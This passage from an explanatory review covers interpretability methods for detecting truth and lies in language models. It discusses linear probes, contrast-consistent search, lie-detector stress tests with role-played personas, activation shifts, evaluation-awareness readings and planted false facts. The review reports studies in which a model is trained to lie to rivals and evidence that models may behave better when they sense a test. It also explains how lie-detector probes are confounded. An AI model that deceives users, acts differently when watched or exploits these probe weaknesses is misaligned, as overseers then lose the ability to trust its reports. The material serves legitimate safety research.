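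The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The sum inside the brackets would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p would be 0.88. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, and the language model does not change. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

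The choice of token matters because a language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activation at the first word contains no information about later words. To find suitable tokens, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models a text ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If the replacement made "TRUE" more likely as the next word, that activation influenced the answer. The influential activations were at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the text. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but is not yet producing an answer.

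Researchers then test the probe on statements that they left out of training, preferably about other topics. They often report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs of one true and one false statement, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would label only three of the five statements correctly. An AUROC near zero means that the probe responds reliably to something that runs opposite to truth in the test.

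### What a probe's accuracy shows

A successful probe shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers often conclude more than this. Probes can decode a lot of information even from networks with random weights, whose activations still depend on the input.

A probe may also score well because it learns the task itself, whether or not the model represents the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed on this task only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real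 task and 71.2% on the control, while a more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The complex probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe learned random labels almost as well.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. One solution is to build the control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when researchers transplanted them. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position. As a control, the researchers trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In Llama 3.1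 8B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than the control probes', so the real probes were detecting more than position.

A model may not use information that is present in its activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes text classifiers that did not use a certain concept. A probe for the concept was about 50% accurate when the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task. Its accuracy rose as the concept and the task became more correlated in the data, because the probe could use features of the task instead. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone whose uncle always gives bad stock tips. She can make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but he doesn't believe her forecasts or act on them.

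For such reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means, such as changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark ran such a test by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In Llama 2 13B, a direction computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85. A direction from ordinary training on the same statements scored 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

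But a third direction scored 0.70, even though it came from text that made no factual claims and only ended in a probable or improbable word. It was a poor probe for truth. It may have worked in this experiment because the true statements were also the more probable text. An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's answers without showing that the direction represents truth.

### Negated statements

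Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. A probe trained on other topics labelled 82% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 57%.

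An accuracy of 37% suggests that the probe was responding to something that negation doesn't change, such as how strongly "earth" and "sun" are associated. Marks and Tegmark's figures show how this can happen. In Llama 2 70B, truth and text probability were correlated at 0.85 for statements that a city is in a certain country, but at −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model still assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

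They found that probes generalised better after training on both statements and their opposites. Probes trained only on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability ran in opposite directions, so a truth probe that succeeds on those sets must detect more than plausibility. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then explained the earlier failure. True and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and another when they are negated, and each of these combines a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation. A detector that learned both the general and the reversing direction was 95% accurate on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe. In the online discussion of the paper, the researchers accepted that the general direction might be a mixture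 of features, and so might fail under some untested change.

Language models may learn to represent something like truth because it helps them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the network predict later text, and it learned to separate the two linearly. However, a model that learned this way from the internet might represent what reliable sources say, which is not always true.

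Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training statements can fully solve this problem. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, and these also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would pass the same tests as a probe that detects truth alone.

### Searching for truth without labels

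Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It trains a probe to make the probabilities of the two, p⁺ and p⁻, both consistent and confident by minimising the average of:

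(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in that model, information about the right answer was still present when the output became less accurate.

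But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss under this formula by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, not just truth. It gives the pair 1 and 0 when the question has the feature, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. Which feature the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

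To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then identified Alice's opinion instead of the review's. People's opinions are common in ordinary text, unlike an added "Banana", and a researcher without labels might not notice that a probe had found one. Levinstein and Herrmann had already obtained accuracies of only 50% to 57% when they paired factual statements with their negations. Most of their probes had learned which statement contained the negation.

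### The anti-factual personas

Later researchers mostly returned to labelled data, and many trained probes to detect lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on false statements that models make in character. The study created 15 "anti-factual" personas, five each from real life, fiction and history, including a flat-earther, a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and a Ptolemaic astronomer. A system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, described each persona without telling the model how to answer.

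Each persona received about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its views contradict the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona. An automated judge and then one of the researchers checked the answers. The 1,486 questions that remained yielded 8,916 responses.

If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, testing a role-playing model for lies requires deciding what it believes. Von Klinski and colleagues defined a model's default belief as the position that its ordinary assistant character consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, which they checked by sampling five answers to each question. They counted any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if it suits the persona. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false answer misinforms the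 user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

This dataset also excludes every question that the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant's default belief therefore always matches the fact, and researchers cannot use the dataset to tell which of the two a probe detects. To do so, they would need questions that a model reliably gets wrong, such as questions about false claims that researchers have planted in it.

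In the original conversations, true answers always follow the assistant prompt and false answers always follow a persona prompt, so the system prompt alone is enough to tell whether an answer is true. To remove this clue, the researchers also placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt, as if the model had written both in character.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

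*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used truth probes in a related study, and the paper (2026) acknowledges that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for likelihood and two other confounds by making the true answer the one that a probe would reject if it followed the confound:

- **Likelihood:** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds in which most answers have been wrong, another wrong answer is far more probable than a right one.
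- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to disagree with her. The true answer contradicts Nora's belief.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. In reply to "What is 7+6?", the true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for one new probe and nine earlier ones, two of which are versions of the same design.

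| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
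| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie: honest and deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat: true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
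| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt, while the DolusChat probe barely changed. This difference may come from their training data. DolusChat pairs a true and a false reply to the same prompt, so its probe could not learn to rely on the prompt. The Did-You-Lie data used one system prompt to request honesty and another to request deception. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so inserting answers that the model would not have written after a given prompt does not explain the fall.

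Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception, based on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.196 on the original conversations and 0.000 on persona belief, so it was inverted on those two tests. But the compliance test does not predict the persona results well. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on compliance and 0.901 with the shared persona prompt. Following a rule about brackets and staying in character may be different kinds of compliance for a model.

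### Why two cells are not enough

Truth and compliance can combine in four ways. When a researcher asks a model to state a fact, a true statement does what the request asked and a false one does not. A probe trained on such statements sees only two of the four cells:

| | Follows the instruction | Breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ordinary data: asked for a fact, "Krasnodar is in Russia" | Added data: told always to answer no, "Yes" to "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" |
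| **False** | Added data: told always to answer no, "No" to the same question | Ordinary data: asked for a fact, "Krasnodar is in South Africa" |

Suppose the probe's score is a·t + b·c, where t is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and c is 1 for an answer that follows the instruction and −1 for one that breaks it. In the ordinary data, t and c are always equal, so the score is (a + b)t, and only the sum of a and b matters. A pure truth probe with a = 4 and b = 0 and a probe with a = 1 and b = 3, which relies mostly on compliance, both give true answers 4 and false ones −4.

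In the other cells, c is the opposite of t, so the score is (a − b)t. The truth probe still scores true answers 4 and false ones −4, but the other probe scores true answers −2 and false ones 2, so its AUROC is zero. Adding statements from the ordinary cells would not reveal this difference. If training includes all four cells, the probe ranks answers correctly only if a + b and a − b are both positive, which means the weight on truth must exceed the weight on compliance.

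Other earlier probes had different gaps in their training data. The two that used opposing instructions paired both with the same true statements, so their data contained no false statements. In the Did-You-Lie data, false answers came after an instruction to deceive and true answers came after an instruction to be honest. Every answer complied with its instruction, so nothing in training made the probe insensitive to compliance.

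*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading a two-cell probe can be. In its experiment, a prompt gave Gemma 2 9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewarded the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model learned to lie to rivals every time. With allies, the true bit is also the required answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to detect either one. In conversations with rivals, where the required answer is the opposite bit, this probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer and 0.006 for the truth. The low score for truth therefore does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

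A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000 for truth. It had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just detected a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. Even so, the result shows that a near-zero AUROC is not evidence that the information is gone. Training on both kinds also requires labelled examples of lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

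Von Klinski and colleagues filled the two empty cells with questions whose system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and labelled each answer as true or false. The model gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability it assigned to the two, so these cases also separate truth from likelihood.

The new probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed its training data to remove those confounds. Its persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas. Adding the new cases to the city and translation statements raised the score with the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The researchers had already raised that score more, from 0.607 to 0.898, without adding any statements, by reading the activation at the marker that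 ends a reply instead of at the statement's last token.

### Confounds that remain

On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 in the original conversations and at least 0.99 on all three confound tests, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. The follow-up question may contribute to the low score, because the model is still in character when it answers. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist might well say it lied if it had just said that the Moon landing was real. Cooney (2026), who introduced this probe in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

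Even with the shared persona prompt, the true and false answers differ in tone, because the model wrote the true ones as an assistant and the false ones in character. On the Moon landing, the assistant cites "expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist finds it "obvious" that the government faked it. A probe that responded to tone could score well without detecting truth. Researchers could check for this by including questions that the persona would answer correctly in its own voice.

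The new probe also did worse on some personas than on others. It never averaged below 0.900 across the personas on any of the three models, but it scored 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt. Fictional personas were the hardest for it on every model. The researchers suggest that models learn so much about these invented worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

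### Comparison with infant research

Truth and compliance coincide in a probe's training data, much as the impossible event in the rotating-screen experiment also showed the familiar movement. In both cases, a crossed design, which varies the two factors independently, helps separate them. The confound tests also resemble Moore and Cocas's addition experiment, in which the rival explanations predicted opposite results.

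But a low-level explanation of a probe's score may be only about the probe, unlike a low-level explanation of looking time, which is about the infant. Researchers choose the probe's training statements and labels, and training finds a direction that separates the statements by label. When Llama played a flat-earther, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.328, but the new probe scored 0.976 on the same answers from the same model. The low score therefore doesn't show that Llama loses track of the facts in that role. If looking time fails to reveal a belief, an infant researcher can try another measure, but she can't retrain the infant's gaze on better examples as she could retrain a probe.

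This freedom makes a probe's failure less informative about the model, and it also lets a probe succeed more easily for the wrong reason. Training searches thousands of numbers for any combination that matches the labels, so it can easily find a shortcut if the statements contain one. Testing won't reveal the shortcut if the test statements share it, as they did when each system prompt came with only one kind of answer.

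Probes have one advantage over looking times. A theorist can often explain a difference in looking times in either direction, but a supervised probe's labels determine in advance which end of the scale means "true", so a score below 0.5 counts against the probe. Researchers lose this advantage if they choose the direction after seeing results. For example, with the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, researchers reversed the intuitive direction because the opposite one worked better in their own tests.

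## Activation shifts

A probe scores one activation at a time, while an activation shift compares two. If h(A) and h(B) are a model's activations in conditions A and B, at the same layer and a comparable token, it is:

shift = h(B) − h(A)

A and B may be paired inputs, such as sentences about a possible and an impossible event. They may also be two turns of one conversation, or the same input before and after further training. Comparing activations across training needs the most care, because training can change what the numbers in an activation represent. The activations could then shift even if the model's beliefs stayed the same.

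### Projecting a shift onto a direction

Suppose a model reads a description of a town, followed by "The bridge is open". Its activations have just three numbers, and a truth probe has supplied the direction w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a length of 1. If the text also mentions that engineers have closed the bridge, the activation shifts by (−3, −1, 2). The projection of this shift onto w is:

(−3 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0) = −3

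The activation has moved three units towards "false". The table compares this with three other additions, all with invented numbers.

| Text added before "The bridge is open" | Shift | Overall size | Projection onto w |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Engineers have closed the bridge" | (−3, −1, 2) | 3.7 | −3.0 |
| "The bridge is shut, engineers say" | (−3, −2, 4) | 5.4 | −3.6 |
| "Engineers have repainted the library" | (−1, 0, 6) | 6.1 | −0.8 |
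| The description of the town again | (−0.5, 0, 3) | 3.0 | −0.4 |

The news about the library causes the largest shift but has little to do with the bridge. Activations also reflect topic, wording and position in the text, so almost any change of input shifts them, whether or not the shift affects what the model does next. The size of a shift is therefore even less informative than dishabituation, which shows that an infant distinguished two events but not what she believed about either.

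The last three rows are controls. An irrelevant change shows how far the projection moves when the news has no bearing on the statement. The irrelevant change should be at least as large overall as the relevant one, because a larger disturbance can shift the activations more along any direction. Here it accounts for 0.8 of the three units, if the effects add together. Rewording the news should leave the projection roughly the same, and a big difference would suggest that the direction responds to phrasing. Repeating text within the input is a useful control because it adds length and familiarity without adding information. Running the same input twice is not, because the activations will be identical apart from rounding.

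### Irrelevant premises

Truth probe readings often shift in response to irrelevant changes, when they should stay the same. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how probe readings for a statement changed when other sentences came before it. In one example, the statement answered the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the sentences before it stated that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter.

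One probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on statements without premises, had an average reading of 0.50 when there were no premises. Relevant premises raised it to 0.78 for statements they supported and lowered it to 0.24 for statements they contradicted. These shifts are in the directions expected from sensible updating, but unrelated premises moved the readings 0.90 times as far as relevant ones on average, and strings of random characters moved them 1.04 times as far.

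These ratios don't measure the direction of each shift, so irrelevant text may have raised some readings and lowered others. Averaging over many statements would hide this, but a researcher interpreting the shift for a single statement could mistake it for a change of belief. Training the probe on statements with premises reduced the ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, so irrelevant text still had about half the effect of relevant information.

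When Schouten and colleagues pushed a premise's activations towards "false" along these directions in Llama 2 13B, the readings for statements the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore does seem to use some of the information along these directions when it processes later statements.

### Possible, improbable and impossible events

Researchers can also find a direction by averaging many shifts. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", and calculated the difference between their activations at the final full stop. They averaged these differences separately for each pairing of probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations projected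 further along the average for the relevant pairing.

In models with at least two billion parameters, this method did at least as well as sentence probability on new datasets for every pair of categories tested. It also did better overall than random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. Results for smaller models were mixed.

Activation directions and probability disagreed most clearly on pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler". The activation directions usually ranked such pairs correctly, but probability systematically ranked them incorrectly because "microscope" is more closely related to scientific research. Relatedness had a similar effect on impossible endings in the surprisal tests. Both measures did well when the sentences contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher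 bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

Lepori and colleagues also used the projections to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are their examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from activation directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
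| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the activations, because the predictions from activations combined projections onto three directions and the others used a single number. But predictions from three random directions also did worse, so the extra numbers do not explain the whole advantage.

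It is less clear what the directions represent. Projections onto the improbable–impossible direction correlated with how likely people judged an event to be, but also with how easily they could imagine it and whether the sentence was grammatical. The researchers offer preliminary evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Adding them to a model's activations made its text less probable under the unmodified model, and the effect increased from improbable to inconceivable, as expected. But the researchers compared this only with no intervention, and adding a random direction might also produce odd text.

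### Truth readings during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked truth readings from turn to turn, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They appended a yes-or-no question and either "Yes" or "No" to the conversation, and used the direction to score the activation at that answer. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true one's, and they added up these margins. A margin is positive when the direction ranks the answers correctly and negative when it reverses them. The subtraction also cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, such as a general drift towards "false" that appeared in one conversation.

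Their first direction came from questions asked without prior conversation. It reversed when a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few wrong answers, so it may have represented the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore trained a second direction on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. Later researchers similarly trained probes on answers that were true but broke an instruction.

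They tested this second direction on two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Gemma's answers changed too. Compared with no conversation, the chakra conversation lowered its accuracy from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. Gemma had not written either conversation, but a consciousness conversation in which it wrote its own replies had a similar effect.

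### Belief, role or direction

Such a reversal has at least three possible explanations. The model may have come to believe the claims about chakras. It may be playing a character who accepts them, so that its activations represent what is true for that character. Or the direction may have stopped separating true from false on this topic, even though the information is still present elsewhere in the activations.

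Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed, and it would be odd for a belief to change that often. They also found much smaller shifts after scripted conversations in which the chatbot wrote a science-fiction story on request, for example about a civilisation inside the sun. This is weaker evidence against a change of belief, because fiction gives a reader no reason to change her beliefs about the sun.

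The direction explanation is harder to rule out. The direction still worked for basic science, so it had not lost its meaning altogether. But it may represent something like "what this speaker would affirm", which matches the truth on neutral topics. Researchers could check this by looking for another direction that separates true from false answers on the topic both before and after the conversation. The new probe in the study of anti-factual personas did something similar for roles set by a system prompt, but it might still fail after a long conversation.

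Two further results show that context can change what a reading means. In a separate experiment, the researchers pushed activations in a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, but this did not happen after the consciousness conversation. The researchers also added an exchange in which the user told the model it had been under evaluation, and the model responded by criticising its claims about chakras. The readings on chakras partly recovered, but the margin for basic science unexpectedly shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

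### Belief updates between turns

A shift between turns is easier to interpret when researchers know how much a rational observer should have learned. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) uses a flight-booking task for which this is known. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, so researchers can calculate exactly how an ideal Bayesian assistant's beliefs about them would change after each choice.

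The main experiments compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had no extra training for the task, one had learned to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, and one had learned to predict the users' actual choices. The researchers subtracted each version's activation at the feedback in round three from that in round four:

shift = h(feedback 4) − h(feedback 3)

They then trained a probe to predict the ideal assistant's change of belief from this shift. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.59 for the model trained on the ideal assistant and 0.53 for the one trained on users' choices. The probe found no comparable signal in the untrained version. All three versions read the same flights and feedback, so if the probe had needed only the raw details of the flights, it should have worked on the untrained version too.

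A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ideal updates. The researchers also state that probes alone cannot show whether a decoded belief has any causal effect on the recommendations. Models whose decoded beliefs were closer to the ideal in a given case did not make choices closer to the ideal.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly, using average activations from cases where the ideal assistant held a strong belief, such as that the user disliked high prices. They measured how often the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The model trained on the ideal assistant scored 0.77, while the one trained on users' choices scored 0.52, close to chance. A random vector of equal length barely changed the answers. The model trained on the ideal assistant therefore makes some use of its encoded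 beliefs. But the experiment inserted a belief rather than the difference between two turns, so it does not show that the model uses the decoded update.

The researchers also transferred these average activations between the two trained models. Activations from the model trained on the ideal assistant raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. This suggests that the two models, which shared a starting point, still had at least partly comparable activations after different training.

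### Commitments produced by the question

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a reading taken after a question may capture a commitment that the question produced. For example, a researcher might tell a model to secretly choose a number from one to ten and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, she asks for the number and the model answers "7". Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for taking this answer as evidence that the model had already chosen 7.

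A language model's state depends on the text it has processed, so if every run of the game has the same text up to the final question, the model is in the same state each time. It then picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, and some runs give 7 while others give 3. Because the earlier state was the same in every run, it can't have contained a choice of 7 in some runs and 3 in others.

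Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he only told the models to choose an option secretly, their answers were spread over ten options and seemed to drift when he asked at different points in the conversation. When the text stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared. Other researchers had interpreted similar drift as a changing belief about a secret, but these results suggest that there may have been no secret.

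The argument applies most strongly to choices that should differ between runs. A belief that Paris is in France would be the same in every run, so identical states are not evidence against it. But any question adds text and changes the activations. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have shifted the role the model was playing. Asking the same question at every turn does not fully solve this, because the question may have different effects after different conversations. Shkolnikov thinks activations may be better evidence than later answers, but they avoid his objection only if researchers record them before asking the question.

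### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

AI companies also use internal readings to check whether a model distinguishes tests from real use, since a model that does might behave better when tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, concludes that the model can largely make this distinction in its internal representations, but reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

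One confound is that tests look different from ordinary conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used real chats and standard test questions to derive a direction in the activations of six open models. The direction separated the two with a peak AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at least 93.9% of the models' responses did not mention being tested. The direction may represent a belief about being tested or just the style of exam questions. Pushing activations along it made the models talk about tests more often, which shows that the direction is connected to the topic, but not that the models had believed they were being tested.

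*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) included two of the necessary controls. After researchers rewrote the prompts, models could no longer reliably say which were tests, but a probe trained on the original format still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. In an eight-billion-parameter model, pushing activations along the test direction changed performance on three tasks, while random directions had no effect. Pushing towards "test" made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect if it behaved better when it thought it was being tested.

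Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's representations linked to being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse, an effect in the expected direction (system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in real use. Researchers could check this by suppressing the representations during realistic harmful requests that show no signs of being a test. If the model became more cooperative there too, that would support Anthropic's alternative explanation.

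## Tests on models with planted beliefs

When a probe or an activation shift gives an odd reading, researchers usually can't tell whether the measure is wrong or the model believes something odd, because they don't know what the model believes. One solution is to plant a belief in the model and check whether the measure detects it.

### Experimental access to infants and models

In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, the order of the events affected how long infants looked. Researchers couldn't find out how a particular infant would have responded to the other order, because seeing the first event had already changed the infant. They can test a language model in both orders, because giving it the same text restores the same state, as in Shkolnikov's secret-number game. No fatigue or learning carries over from one trial to the next.

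Researchers who have a model's parameters can also record every activation, change any of them and see how this affects the output. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models, because the developers don't give access to the activations.

Researchers can give infants new information, as Baillargeon and Graber did by showing them two rabbits. But they can't confirm that an infant took it in, or compare her with a copy of herself who never received it. With planted beliefs, model researchers can test whether a procedure can detect an expectation at all, which is the kind of check Wynn wanted from her critics.

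Testing many copies of one model is like testing one infant many times, so researchers still need to test several different models before they generalise.

### Planting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. Some were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors or false versions of recent events. The most plausible ones were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

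The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** They put the fact in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions that Claude had written.
- **Editing:** They changed the parameters that link a subject to an attribute, such as cake baking to its usual temperature.
- **Synthetic documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

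Researchers tested whether a planted fact generalised by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write different code for a smart oven and give a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models used the planted facts in such tasks when the facts were planted by prompting or by training on documents, but mostly not when they were planted by model editing.

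The researchers challenged models on facts planted by prompting or by document training. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often stopped affirming the fact, while document-trained models usually continued to affirm it unless it was egregiously false. Extra reasoning made little difference to the document-trained models.

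Some models passed one test and failed another. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Ordinary and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They took a model to represent a planted fact as true only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Most facts passed this test, whether planted by prompting or by document training, but the most egregiously false ones did not.

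This result raises doubts about the probe, because prompted models often abandoned their planted facts under pressure. The probe may not distinguish believing a fact from going along with it. Alternatively, prompting may change what the model represents, but only until someone challenges the fact.

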